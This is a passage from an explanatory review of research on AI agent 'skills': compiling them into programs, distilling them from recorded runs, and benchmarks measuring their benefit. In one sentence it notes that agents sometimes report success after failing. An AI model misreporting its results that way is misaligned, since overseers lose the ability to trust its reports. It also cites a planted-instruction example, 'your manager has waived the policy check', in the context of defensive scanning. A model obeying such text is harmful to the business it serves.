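2. **Building an intermediate program.** The model expresses the requirements in a small language of 13 instructions. Some request a judgment or a piece of text from a model, some run code or use an outside system, and some control the order of steps. One instruction hands an open-ended subtask to an agent, for cases where the skill doesn't specify the method.
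3. **Validating the program.** Every value has a declared type, such as "agreement status", so software can confirm that a step receives the right kind of input and that an earlier step has produced it. Whether the program means the same as the original skill is a matter for a model to judge. The system attempts repairs, and compilation fails if errors remain after a set number of rounds.
4. **Generating the harness.** Fixed rules translate the intermediate program into Jac, a programming language with built-in support for model calls. No model takes part in this stage, so the skill can't acquire a new interpretation here.

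In the health-privacy example, a SELECT instruction has the model decide whether the input contains protected health information. If it does, an OBSERVE instruction looks up the company's agreement in a registry. A BRANCH instruction then leads to the sending step if the agreement is valid and to a result of "blocked" if it isn't. The finished program therefore has no path that sends data the model has identified as protected health information without a valid agreement. But the program still relies on the model to identify that information, so if the model fails to recognize it in a patient's visit summary, the program may never check the agreement.

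Dantanarayana and colleagues tested SIGIL on 11 public skills for work such as security audits, privacy compliance and clinical reports. They wrote three tasks for each skill and ran each task three times with four models: Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.2, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. When the models read the skill as text, adherence averaged between 26% and 54%, depending on the model. Adherence was 100% for all four models when they ran programs compiled by Opus 5, and between 96% and 100% with programs compiled by two other models.

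Opus 5 also reached 100% when it ran programs it had compiled itself, so the benefit didn't come only from weaker models using a stronger model's interpretation of the skill. Improving the text helped far less. In a comparison with GPT-4o, adherence rose from 32.6% to 37.2% after an optimizer revised the instructions over 45 trials, using feedback on individual requirements and their order.

The exact figures deserve some caution. GPT-5 judged adherence, and it could see the structure of the compiled programs as well as the record of each run. It compared them with lists of requirements that it had drafted and human experts had corrected. The scoring was also strict about order. Suppose the refund skill's list contained only the four steps, and the rule about order applied to both the policy check and the payment. An agent that did all four steps but paid before checking the policy would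 fail two of them and score 50%. It would score 80% under the scoring used earlier, which counts the order as a fifth requirement.

The 100% score also calls for caution because the programs didn't enforce every requirement. In those compiled by Opus 5, the program's structure covered 83.7% of the requirements on average, and the rest remained as instructions to a model. If the score is accurate, the models, including a small one, followed all of those instructions too. They may have, since each call contained only the text for one step, but the judge may also have scored too leniently. Leniency alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference from 54% or less, because a program that controls the order of steps can't skip one.

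Dantanarayana and colleagues also tested whether compiled skills help agents complete tasks, using all 87 tasks in SkillsBench, a benchmark that supplies skills with its tasks. An outer agent chose which skills to use and received them either as text or as programs compiled by Opus 5. The score is the average share of automated checks passed per task. Compiled skills raised it over text skills by 35.7 percentage points for GPT-4o, 34.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, 20.8 for Claude Opus 5 and 3.5 for GLM-5.2, so the gains don't track model strength. In some runs, GPT-4o and GLM-5.2 called the compiled programs piece by piece instead of handing over a whole procedure, so the outer agent still made some decisions about order.

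On the 11 compliance skills, compiled programs used 21% to 45% fewer tokens in total with three of the models, excluding compilation. Llama-3.1-8B used 2.13 times as many because it completed the procedure with the compiled programs but had often stopped early when reading the text. Tokens per model call fell by a factor of four to six for every model.

All of this depends on the compiler reading the skill correctly. Programs compiled by Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 contained every requirement on the experts' lists, and those compiled by GPT-5.6-Sol contained 97.5%. These figures don't measure whether a compiler also added requirements that weren't in the skill. Dantanarayana and colleagues compiled each skill only once with each model, so it is unclear how much the results vary between compilations.

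A misreading matters more in a compiled skill than in one the model reads as text on every run. Suppose the refund skill gives customers 30 days to return a product, and the compiler counts from the order date instead of the delivery date. The compiled skill will wrongly refuse every customer who asks within 30 days of delivery but more than 30 days after ordering. A model that reads the text each time might make this mistake in some runs and not in others. The compiled version is more consistent, and once someone notices the error, they can find and fix it in one place.

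### The strongest constraint is a workflow

A SIGIL program fits the definition of a workflow, because code decides which step comes next. Like other workflows, it is weak on cases that nobody foresaw, such as the gift return. In a compiled refund skill, the model might receive only a description of the damage and the question of whether the policy covers it. Such narrow calls save tokens, but they also keep the model from seeing anything else that is wrong.

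Premise 3 therefore involves a trade-off. A text skill lets the model adapt at every step but restricts it only weakly, and in Han and colleagues' tests even the best agents missed more than a third of the requirements they were scored on. A compiled skill restricts the model strongly because it leaves the model few decisions. The agent still decides whether to start the skill, which is the *q* of the earlier calculation, and compiling the skill does not improve that decision.

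## Turning recorded experience into skills

People wrote most of the skills in the experiments described so far. Premise 4 is that skills can also come from stored experience. The usual method is distillation, in which a model turns trajectories into a shorter, general procedure. Distilled skills differ from self-generated skills, which an agent writes before attempting a task, without using recorded runs.

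Two earlier systems established this approach. Voyager (2023), a Minecraft agent, stored programs that had worked and improved them with feedback from the game. Agent Workflow Memory (2024) extracted routines from records of agents using websites and removed details specific to a single case. Despite the word "workflow" in its name, it is a kind of memory.

### From fifty refunds to one skill

Suppose the shop has records of fifty refunds and wants to distill a refund skill from them.

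A system that turns recorded experience into skills first has to collect the runs and group those that belong to the same kind of task. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how Zep Agent Skills, their company's commercial service, does this. The service counts a failed attempt and its successful retry as one piece of evidence. Otherwise, a single voucher order that took six attempts could look like a common pattern.

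Next, someone or something has to mark each run as a success or a failure. Agents sometimes report success when they have failed, so Zep relies on outcomes that a tool, an authorized person or an outside system has confirmed. Lee and colleagues point out that one label for a whole run, even a correct one, doesn't show which of its many actions caused the outcome. If the agent paid before checking the policy in ten of the fifty runs and the right customers got their money, all ten count as successes. The records then contain two different orders of steps, and the labels give no reason to prefer either one.

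*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu et al., 2026) used a model to find the recurring procedure. The model read each run separately and listed patterns that had led to success or failure. It then merged these lists in groups, removing duplicates and reconciling differences, until one list remained. In the refund example, "check the policy before paying" would probably remain in the final list because forty runs did it that way.

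The skill also needs conditions for starting and stopping. Zep has separate fields for when to use a skill, when not to use it and when to stop, and its entries must cite events in the recorded runs. A field stays empty if the runs contain no evidence for it, so recordings of fifty ordinary refunds might well leave "when not to use" empty. One of Zep's skills, for a simulated household, gives eight steps for cooling an object and putting it somewhere, and most steps include what the agent should see afterwards.

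Reading a skill is a poor way to verify that it works. Huang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 pairs of skills and asked which would work better. It was right on 46.4% of 151 pairs, about the same as guessing. When the skills' effects on the success rate differed by at least five percentage points, it usually picked the worse one and was right only 15.8% of the time.

They then found three features that distinguished the better skills: naming specific ways to fail, giving concrete actions, and listing risky actions to avoid. With these as criteria, the model judged 73.8% of the same pairs correctly. That figure is probably too high, because the criteria came from comparing skills in the same experiments. Adding the criteria to the instructions for writing skills is a better test, and it improved results in all nine combinations tried, by 1.55 points on average.

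The safest check is to try the skill on tasks set aside for testing, as SKILL-DISCO did with its functions. Zep releases new skills without running them, after checking their citations and scanning their text for problems such as customer data or planted instructions. For example, a customer could write "your manager has waived the policy check", and the model that builds the skill might copy this as a rule.

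Finally, the system stores the skill. Zep keeps every version, so people can restore an older one, and it adjusts a skill's search rank based on confirmed results.

### Keeping branches and rare cases

A model that summarizes fifty refunds may merge the two voucher cases into the ordinary procedure or leave them out. Zhang and colleagues designed *Workflow-to-Skill* to prevent this. It treats past runs as evidence about a procedure's structure and sorts that evidence into three parts before writing instructions. The first part contains the steps and the paths between them, the second contains each step's purpose and decision criteria, and the third contains the tools, checks and output rules that the steps need.

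For the refund skill, the first part would have two paths from the policy check, one to payment and one to a refusal. The second part would include the return period as a criterion for the check, and the third would include the payment tool.

The system drafts a procedure for each path, merges the steps that the paths share, and keeps the branches separate. It also records whether each statement comes directly from a run, is inferred from repeated behavior, or has no support in the runs. If no run includes a refusal, the finished skill should mark that case as unobserved or tell the agent to ask, rather than include an invented rule. The system then checks for missing branches, contradictions and vague steps, and revises only the faulty parts.

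Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 70 existing skills. They collected ten runs for each path through a skill, rebuilt the skill from those runs, and compared its behavior with the original's. Their method scored 0.503 and Anthropic's skill-creation tool scored 0.455, a relative improvement of 10.5%. The score measures fidelity to the original skill, not whether agents complete more tasks. On skills that combine steps and tools but have no explicit decision criteria, Anthropic's tool scored higher, at 0.550 against 0.480.

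Every path had ten runs, so the test contained no rare cases of the kind that matter to the shop. The method can preserve a branch that appears in the fifty records, but it cannot add one that is missing from all of them.

### The same runs as memory and as a skill

*Demystifying Agent Skills* contains the most direct test of Premise 4. The researchers gave agents the same trajectories either as workflow memory or as a skill, and also ran the agents with neither. The agents were Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2 and Terminal-Bench Pro, which test command-line work, and from SkillsBench.

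They kept only tasks on which an agent had sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. For each task, they chose sets of five earlier runs in six mixes, ranging from five successes to five failures. They turned each set into a cleaned-up record, which served as workflow memory, and a SKILL.md file. The agent then attempted the task again.

The researchers matched Codex runs in 528 triples. Each triple has one run with the skill, one with workflow memory and one with no experience, all on the same task. The success rates were 61.9% with skills, 55.9% with workflow memory and 59.1% with no experience.

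| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Skill against workflow memory | +6.06 | 0.76 to 11.36 |
| Skill against no experience | +2.84 | −2.27 to 7.95 |
| Workflow memory against no experience | −3.22 | −8.14 to 2.08 |

Only the first interval excludes zero. The triples therefore support the claim that a skill works better than workflow memory made from the same runs, but they don't establish that it works better than no recorded experience.

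Even the first result is less certain than it looks. The 528 triples come from only 88 tasks, each used once in each of the six mixes. The same run without experience was apparently reused for all six, since 59.1% is 52 out of 88. The interval seems to treat the triples as independent, so it is probably too narrow, and its lower end is already close to zero.

The full results, with five attempts per task in each condition, look better for skills. Weighting the published rates by the number of tasks gives Codex about 66% with skills, 53% with workflow memory and 55% with no experience. The same calculation for Gemini gives 63%, 57% and 52%. Skills may well have raised both agents' rates on these tasks by around 11 points over no experience, although the researchers give no interval for these averages. Most of Codex's difference between skills and workflow memory comes from Terminal-Bench 2,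 where the averages are 70% and 36%. On Terminal-Bench Pro they are almost equal.

The comparison changed both the form of the experience and how it reached the model. The researchers appended workflow memory to the task instructions but put the skill in a folder that the agent could open. The change in delivery may explain some of the difference.

### What changed in the runs

A language model read the three runs in each triple and labeled how the skill or memory had affected the outcome. It labeled 65.7% of the skills "procedural anchoring", meaning they supplied something like a usable order of steps, a sequence of tools or a plan for checking the result. It labeled only 4.5% "knowledge injection", meaning they supplied a fact the agent lacked. Other possible labels were a warning that the agent heeded, no meaningful use, and harmful advice.

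A web programming task shows what anchoring can look like. The agent had to make a slow checkout page respond within 800 milliseconds while still calling an outside service. The page needed a user record, settings and a profile, and could request the profile only after receiving the user record. Without experience, the agent wrote a version that responded in 7 milliseconds but failed the test for apparently skipping the outside service. With workflow memory, the agent's version waited for both the user record and the settings before requesting the profile, which took 915 milliseconds. The skill included the rule to start a dependent request as soon as the result it needs arrives, and the agent followed it, reducing the time to about 712 milliseconds. A capable model presumably knows this rule already, but the skill supplied it when it was needed.

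The labels should be treated with some caution. People checked the categories against a sample of runs, but a model alone labeled the 528 triples. It labeled 10.4% of the runs with no experience as successes guided by a skill, although the researchers had not given those agents one. The labels also describe only how a skill seemed to be involved in a run, which is weaker evidence than an experiment that removes the procedure and keeps the facts.

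Failures in setting up the software environment fell from 5.3% of runs without experience to 1.7% with workflow memory and 0.2% with skills. This makes sense, because once one run has found a missing package or the right path, the next agent can read the fix in a skill. But the 5.3% is only 28 labels, probably from about five tasks, because the same 88 runs are counted repeatedly. Errors in the algorithm itself changed little, from 8.3% without experience to 7.4% with skills.

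Runs with workflow memory timed out more often, in 10.6% of cases, compared with 4.4% with skills and 1.7% with no experience. The researchers attribute this to the long explorations and failed attempts that remain in the records and distract the agent. Their token counts don't clearly support this explanation. On 83 tasks with complete data, runs with workflow memory used an average of 426,000 tokens, fewer than the 522,000 with skills. But a run that stops early uses fewer tokens, so the explanation could still be right.

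To test whether any short piece of procedural advice would have helped as much as a skill, the researchers gave Gemini two simpler aids on 26 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2. One was a plan of three to five steps based only on the task instructions. The other was a template, derived from earlier runs, in which the agent had to define success first and then check its work against that definition.

| Help given to the agent | Success |
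|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Short plan | 47.7% |
| Template for checking | 59.2% |
| Workflow memory | 62.3% |
| Skill | 79.2% |

Brevity alone evidently doesn't explain the gain, since the short plan didn't help. The rates for workflow memory and skills match those for the mix of five successes, so the comparison reflects favorable conditions. It also lacks a version where the agent gets the skill's exact words as ordinary text.

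Huang and colleagues ran part of that missing test. They rewrote the same skills as numbered lists, bullet points, checklists and prose, and found no significant difference between the formats for any of six models. Changing which model distilled the skill made a clear difference for five of the six. The benefit of a distilled skill probably comes much more from what the distilling model selects and generalizes than from the SKILL.md format.

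### Learning from successes and failures

A skill's quality depends heavily on the runs it was made from. The table gives success rates (in percent) from *Demystifying Agent Skills* for the two most extreme mixes of runs.

| Agent and benchmark | No experience | Memory, five successes | Skill, five successes | Memory, five failures | Skill, five failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Terminal-Bench 2 | 59.4 | 44.5 | 75.5 | 28.4 | 51.6 |
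| Codex, SkillsBench | 50.8 | 52.5 | 72.5 | 58.3 | 45.0 |
| Codex, Terminal-Bench Pro | 53.9 | 73.3 | 74.5 | 47.9 | 43.0 |
| Gemini, Terminal-Bench 2 | 50.0 | 62.3 | 79.2 | 52.3 | 47.7 |
| Gemini, SkillsBench | 47.6 | 55.2 | 74.3 | 42.9 | 41.0 |
| Gemini, Terminal-Bench Pro | 56.2 | 53.1 | 66.9 | 47.7 | 46.2 |

Compared with using no experience, skills distilled from five successful attempts improved results in all six comparisons, and skills distilled from five failed attempts worsened them in all six. An agent that has never solved a task can apparently perform worse if it distills skills from its attempts.

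Workflow memory did better than skills in 11 of the 36 combinations of agent, benchmark and mix, and tied in one. The 11 include five of the six combinations with only failures. They also include every mix containing a failure for Gemini on Terminal-Bench Pro, where memory from four successes and one failure reached 69.2%, compared with 63.1% for the skill. One possible reason is that distillation commits to an interpretation, so if the model misunderstands why the runs failed, the skill contains that misunderstanding. Workflow memory still contains a record of what happened.

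Failed runs can be useful material. When Huang and colleagues varied the share of successful runs, pools with only failures consistently did worst, but the best mix depended on the tasks. For household tasks, the best mix was mostly failures, which exposed invalid actions and dead ends. Lee and colleagues tested short, separate lessons on crafting and science tasks. They found that lessons from failed runs alone helped more than lessons from successful runs alone, and that using both helped most. Failed runs can supply warnings like these, but a complete procedure probably needs at least one run that reached the end.

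*Demystifying Agent Skills* also tests whether the distilling model needs to know which runs succeeded, by comparing skills written from the same runs with and without outcome labels. With three successes and two failures on Terminal-Bench 2, removing the labels lowered Codex's success rate from 78.1% to 58.7% and Gemini's from 74.6% to 40.0%. Without labels, a model may copy a failed approach as if it were the right one.

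Copying failed approaches can't be the whole explanation. With five successes and no failures, there is no failed approach to copy, and removing the labels indeed made almost no difference for Codex on Terminal-Bench 2. For Gemini, however, removing them lowered success from 79.2% to 42.3%, below its rate with no experience. Perhaps a model writes a more tentative skill when the runs aren't labeled as successes, or perhaps something else differed between the two sets of experiments. On Terminal-Bench Pro, Gemini did better without labels in three of the six mixes. The labels generally helped, but these results make it hard to say by how much.

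### Repeating a task and doing a new one

*Demystifying Agent Skills* tested its skills on the same tasks that had supplied the trajectories. The prompt for writing the skills specified a general procedure without task-specific paths or data, so the skills shouldn't have been stored answers. But a skill distilled from five runs of a task can still record which package the task needs or which mistake is easy to make on it. The experiment therefore measures how well an agent repeats a task it has already attempted, and provides little evidence about tasks that are only similar.

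Chalef and colleagues tested Zep in much the same way. A strong model attempted each task, Zep compiled skills from the model's confirmed runs, and three weaker models tried the same tasks. Their pass rates rose by 4.5 to 18.8 points, mostly on tasks the strong model had solved. This may be useful to a business that wants an expensive model to solve a problem once and a cheaper one to repeat the solution. Chalef and colleagues say their main benchmarks don't test transfer to new tasks.

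Gains on new tasks are smaller. Huang and colleagues split the tasks in each of five fields into two halves, distilled skills from a model's runs on the first half, and tested the same model with those skills on the second. They tried six models as agents and five as distillers, for 150 combinations across the five fields. The average gain, calculated from the published results, was about 2.3 points. The skill lowered success in a quarter of the combinations, and the share ranged from 13% for spreadsheets and software repair to 47% for household tasks.

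These figures aren't directly comparable with the 11-point average from repeated tasks, because the models and benchmarks differ. But the gap is large enough to suggest that skills store some information specific to the tasks they came from.

Agent Workflow Memory shows a similar limit. Lee and colleagues tested it on tasks not among its source runs. It raised one model's average score from 79.5 to 81.6 but lowered another's, on a smaller set of tests, from 71.2 to 68.2. The second model's largest loss was on crafting items absent from the source runs, where success fell from 55.3% to 47.0%.

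Most of the routines seem to have been sound. Lee and colleagues examined 68 cases in which an agent with Agent Workflow Memory failed a task that it had always solved without memory. The stored routine was wrong in only 2 cases. In 11, the agent applied a routine outside its proper scope, and in 13 it misused one that did apply. More than half of the failures had no visible link to memory. Distilling routines only from successful runs may keep out false ones, but it doesn't ensure that agents recognize when a sound routine applies.

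Skills can sometimes help with quite different tasks. *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), a study of robots, tested agents that already had a skill for the task. Letting them also choose skills from other tasks raised success on the first attempt by 5.0 to 12.5 points, depending on the model. Agents with only a skill from another task saved time, but whether they succeeded more often depended on the model.

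### Moving skills to other models and roles

A skill is a file, so any compatible agent can load it, but an agent may not benefit from another agent's experience. In one experiment in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Gemini CLI used skills and workflow memory distilled from Codex runs. The experiment changed both the model and the harness, so it can't separate their effects, and the paper reports the results only in a chart.

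Huang and colleagues measured how skills transfer between models, using the same distiller to write one spreadsheet skill from the strongest model's runs and another from the weakest model's. All six models improved with the first skill, by 1.8 to 9.5 points. The second gave smaller gains and lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.0 points. A strong model is not necessarily a good distiller, though. GPT-5.4 had the highest spreadsheet score without skills, but the skills it wrote helped less than those of the other four distillers.

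Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, reached a different conclusion about weak models. In their tests, skills distilled from weaker models' runs transferred better than those from stronger models' runs, perhaps because imperfect runs show more of what can go wrong. Combining runs from several models worked best, and agents using the resulting skills scored 73.1% on new tasks, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% when the runs came from one model. The researchers kept the number of runs fixed, so the advantage doesn't simply come from having more data.

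More diverse experience helped only some systems. Belikova and colleagues also had five systems revise handwritten skills for PDF files, spreadsheets and presentations. With narrow experience, two of the systems raised the share of tests passed on the source tasks by about 14 and 15 points. On new tasks, one gained 2.5 points and the other lost 2.7. With more diverse experience, three of the five improved on new tasks by between 2 and 18 points, one stayed the same and one lost 3.9.

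Another approach is to adapt a skill to a new agent. *Skill Transfer* (2026) runs a strong and a weak agent with the same skill and finds where the weak agent's procedure differs from the strong one's. It then edits the skill to remove those differences and selects the version that performs best on separate tasks.

Differences in purpose can matter as much as differences between models. Belikova and colleagues revised a PDF skill using runs from either project management or data science. In its own field, the revised skill raised scores by 11.7 points for project management and 6.2 for data science. When they swapped the two versions, scores fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Project managers mostly used PDFs to prepare summaries for executives, while data scientists extracted data from them. The shop could have the same problem if its fraud team adopted a refund skill distilled from the complaints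 desk's runs, where agents try to satisfy customers quickly.

### What the finished procedure leaves out

The complaints desk's skill might include the rule "offer store credit if the customer has no receipt". The fraud team can't tell from the rule whether it came from forty refunds or from one customer the manager knew. In their survey of agents that keep information from one session to the next, Ding and colleagues warn that a system may replay a skill from a single successful run where it no longer fits. They also note that condensing a record can remove an exact date or identifier that a later action needs.

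Links to the source runs, as in WikiTrace, can preserve this evidence. In one of Lee and colleagues' crafting tasks, a lesson from a failed run ruled out a procedure that worked, while another lesson recommended it. An agent with only the lessons followed the wrong lesson and failed, but an agent that could open the source runs saw the procedure work in a successful run and completed the task.

In three simulated environments, agents with such links opened a source run in 22% of attempts at easy tasks and 44% of attempts at hard ones. In 43% of the attempts in which they looked, what they found changed their plan. Across all of Lee and colleagues' tests, access to the runs raised the cost per task by 17%. Zep also keeps links to its evidence, but by default it shows them only to human reviewers and omits them from the version that agents read.

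Distillation can also lose the order of steps. If the agent paid before the policy check in some of the shop's successful runs, a distilled skill may list both steps without requiring either to come first. The shop can prevent this by marking each run on its whole trajectory, so that an early payment counts as a failure even when the right customer gets the money. Even if the skill gives the correct order, the agent may not follow it. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) describes agents that have a written procedure but struggle to match it to what they are doing, and leave out intermediate steps.

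Premise 4 is therefore most plausible when a task closely resembles recorded ones and at least some of those succeeded. The shop's ordinary refunds meet this condition, but the returned coffee machine meets it only if the records include a gift return that someone handled correctly.

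## Whether skills raise success and consistency

A shop can test its refund skill by giving an agent the same requests with and without the skill. Two large benchmarks made this kind of comparison, with very different results. Skills raised the average score by 16.6 percentage points in *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and by 0.3 points in *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Neither benchmark tests Premise 5 directly, because both compare skills with no help, while the premise compares them with memory. But skills can hardly make agents reliable if they don't improve on no help.

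### SkillsBench

SkillsBench has 87 tasks in eight domains, drawn from 400 submissions by 142 contributors. Each task includes a written instruction, data, a reference solution, an automated test and one or more skills. SkillsBench estimates that 53 of the tasks would take a human specialist one to four hours and 28 would take longer. An earlier version, with 84 tasks and 7 combinations of model and harness, produced the widely quoted gain of 16.2 points in February 2026. The current version covers 18 combinations.

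Each agent attempts each task three times with the skills and three times without them, always in a fresh copy of the same environment. This paired design keeps task difficulty and agent ability the same in both conditions. The instruction never names a skill, so the agent has to notice and open one itself.

Li and colleagues report the gain in percentage points and also a normalized gain, which is the share of the remaining room for improvement that the skills fill:

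*g* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀)

Here *p*₀ is the pass rate without skills and *p*₁ the pass rate with them. GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness went from 46.8% to 66.5%. It gained 19.7 points out of a possible 53.2, so *g* is 37%. The measure can make small gains look large for agents that are already close to perfect. A rise from 90% to 95% is five points, but its normalized gain is 50%.

All 18 combinations improved. The table shows seven of them and the average (in percent, with gains in points).

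| Model and harness | Without skills | With skills | Gain | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, OpenHands | 51.5 | 67.3 | 15.8 | 32.6 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8 | 66.5 | 19.7 | 37.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0 | 61.2 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, OpenHands | 42.1 | 53.1 | 11.1 | 19.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 60.8 | 24.8 | 38.7 |
| GLM 5.1, OpenHands | 32.7 | 58.4 | 25.7 | 38.1 |
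| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, OpenHands | 16.0 | 20.1 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Average of all 18 | 33.9 | 50.5 | 16.6 | 25.5 |

The weakest model gained the least, perhaps because it often couldn't carry out the procedure. The harness matters too, since Claude Opus 4.7 gained 7 points more in Claude Code than in OpenHands. Small differences between rows mean little, because the 95% interval around each score is up to six points either way. The scores include some partial credit, but this hardly affects the gain, as the share of runs that solved the task completely rose from 31.3% to 47.7%.

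Gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and media production (24.1), and smallest in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics and operations research (9.7). The other four domains gained between 12.6 and 18.9 points. Some domains have only five or seven tasks, so the exact ranking isn't very informative.

Li and colleagues think skills help most with specialized procedures that models rarely saw in training. In one task, the agent has to use river flow records to identify places at risk of flooding. Without a skill, agents used simple thresholds or the wrong statistical distribution, and their pass rate was 1.9%. The pass rate rose to 68.5% with a skill that named the distribution the US Geological Survey uses for this purpose and gave the function calls to fit it.

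### How many skills, and how long

Tasks that came with one skill gained 18.0 points and tasks with two or three gained 19.0, but tasks with four or more gained only 10.1. Gains were also smaller for tasks with longer skill texts. The two groups with the shortest texts gained 19.0 and 21.5 points, the next group gained 14.5, and the five tasks with the longest texts gained 0.7.

These figures compare different tasks, so they don't show that shortening a skill would improve it. A task that needs five skills probably differs in other ways from one that needs a single skill.

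*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the 41 SkillsBench tasks with at least three skills, keeping the skills the same but varying the instructions for combining them. GPT-5.5 in Codex solved 44.7% without skills and 52.0% with the skills and a general request to use them. A recommended order raised this only to 52.9%. A plan with a goal for each stage raised it to 55.3%, and a map of the intermediate files each step needs and produces raised it to 58.5%. The map also scored highest, or tied for highest, with each of the two other models.

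On the 11 tasks with five or six skills, agents scored 21 to 27 points higher with the map than with the same skills without it. The map also helped on a task with fewer skills, in which the agent had to read dates and totals from photographed receipts and put them in a spreadsheet. The agent passed all three attempts with the map and failed all three under every other arrangement. The map made it save the recognized text and the extracted fields as separate files. In one successful run, it compared the two files, corrected the fields and rebuilt the spreadsheet.

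Large sets of skills may therefore do badly partly because agents struggle to coordinate them. But Cheng and colleagues wrote the plans and maps for each task by hand, so some of the gain may come from human planning.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

Li and colleagues also tested self-generated skills with three of the combinations. In one session, an agent read the task and used Anthropic's skill-creation tool to write skills for it, with instructions not to solve it. An agent in a fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills.

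Pass rates were lower than with no skills at all, by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI. The curated skills had raised pass rates for the same three by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Skills distilled from successful runs did much better in the experiments described earlier, so the problem seems to be writing a skill without any experience of the task.

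Li and colleagues looked for causes in a small number of runs, mostly chosen for their extreme results. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the generated skills. In Claude Code, the sessions for writing skills and solving the task shared one run, and in at least one case writing the skills used up the run before the agent had produced an answer.

Some skills also stated errors as fact. In one task, the agent had to find the mass of an object from a three-dimensional scan. The generated skill stated that the coordinates were in millimeters and included a script to convert them, which made the answer wrong by a factor of a thousand. Li and colleagues later changed the test to accept the millimeter reading as well. In the clearest success, the skill listed the exact parts of the program that the agent had to fix, so the result is weak evidence for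 reuse.

These causes don't fully explain the losses. An unopened skill can't help an agent, but it shouldn't make the agent do worse than it would without one. Writing skills competed with solving tasks only in Claude Code. A few runs are missing from the records for Codex and Gemini CLI, but counting them all as failures would explain only one and three points of the losses, respectively.

### SWE-Skills-Bench

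Han and colleagues built their benchmark's tasks from existing skills. For the October 2026 version, they paired each of 98 public software engineering skills from a marketplace with a real software project. They had a language model read each skill and write ten requirements that should exercise it, such as adding a particular feature to the project. A model then turned each requirement into automated checks.

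Four agent-model combinations attempted every requirement once with the skill and once without, for 98 × 10 × 4 = 3,920 pairs: Codex with GPT-5.4-mini, Codex with Kimi K2.6, Claude Code with Kimi K2.6, and Claude Code with Haiku 4.5. The harness loaded the skill at the start, so the agent didn't have to find it. The score is the average share of checks passed.

The average was 76.6% without skills and 76.9% with them. In 69% of the pairs, the two runs had identical results. Han and colleagues classified four skills as helpful and two as harmful, and detected no effect for the other 92.

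The most helpful skill, viper-configuration, raised the score from 59.6% to 77.3%. Viper is a code library for reading a program's settings, which may come from a file, the operating system's environment or a direct command, so the program needs rules for which takes priority. The agent used the library in all 40 runs with the skill, but in only 20 of the 40 without it. In the other 20, the agent often wrote its own settings reader, which passed the agent's tests but failed the benchmark's checks on priority or data types. On one requirement, the share of checks passed rose from 26.7% to 93.3% with the skill.

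Half the runs without the skill already used Viper, so the skill changed what the agent did only in the other half. A skill for Vitest, a testing tool, shows the same pattern more clearly. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 41.3 points, because without the skill the model installed Vitest for only four of the ten requirements and otherwise submitted untested code. The other three combinations nearly always installed Vitest without the skill, and the skill had no detectable effect on them.

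### What "no detectable effect" means

For each skill, Han and colleagues averaged the results over the four combinations, leaving ten differences, one per requirement. If the skill does nothing, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. Ten differences have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of signs, and the test counts those that would give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one. If they make up less than 5% of the total, the skill counts as helpful or harmful.

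This standard is hard to meet with only ten requirements. Suppose all ten differences are the same size. If nine are positive and one is negative, 22 of the 1,024 possible sign patterns (about 2%) are at least as lopsided, so the skill counts as helpful. If eight are positive and two are negative, 112 patterns (about 11%) are at least as lopsided, so the skill does not count as helpful.

A skill that greatly improves five requirements and leaves the other five unchanged can't pass the test. Only the five changed requirements count in the test, and 2 of their 32 possible patterns are equally extreme, so the p-value can't be lower than 6.25%. The Vitest skill gained 10.1 points on average over the four combinations, and a skill for the data library pandas gained 8.2, but both are among the 92. Han and colleagues say that the label doesn't mean the effect is zero.

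The test can also label skills that have no effect. With 98 skills and a 5% threshold, it would label about five by chance even if none had any effect, and it labeled only six. The result for viper-configuration is probably real, because nine of its ten requirements improved, all four combinations gained, and the reason is visible in the runs. A label such as the one for fastapi-patterns, which gained 3.2 points, is much less certain.

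None of this explains away the average. If public skills typically helped by even a few points, 3,920 pairs would probably show it.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The choice of models can't explain much of the difference between the SkillsBench and SWE-Skills-Bench results, because Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4-mini were tested in both. With skills, they gained 20.6 and 11.5 points in SkillsBench, but each changed by less than one point in SWE-Skills-Bench. Although the harnesses differed, skills also produced large gains in SkillsBench when other models ran in Codex and Claude Code, the harnesses SWE-Skills-Bench used.

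Agents started at 76.6% in SWE-Skills-Bench and 33.9% in SkillsBench, so they had less room to improve in SWE-Skills-Bench, but skills also closed a smaller share of the gap to 100%. They closed a quarter of it in SkillsBench and 1.5% in SWE-Skills-Bench, where the score rose by 0.3 points. Closing a quarter there would have raised the score by about six points. Of the 92 skills with no detectable effect, 35 had baselines below 80%, and for 20 of those the score changed by less than two points. A low baseline doesn't guarantee a large gain in SkillsBench either. Natural science and mathematics started at similar levels, 42.0% and 45.7%, but natural science gained three times as much.

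Software engineering accounts for part of the gap, since the 16 SkillsBench tasks in that domain gained 11.6 points, compared with the benchmark's average of 16.6. One possible reason, from *When Skills Don't Help* (2026), is that skills add less when the environment already gives the agent detailed feedback. A compiler's error message, for example, may contain much of what a coding skill would have supplied. The paper's evidence is inconclusive. In 180 runs on computer-security exercises, skills raised success by 8.9 points, with an interval from −6.8 to 24.6, so the true gain could be zero or larger than the SkillsBench average.

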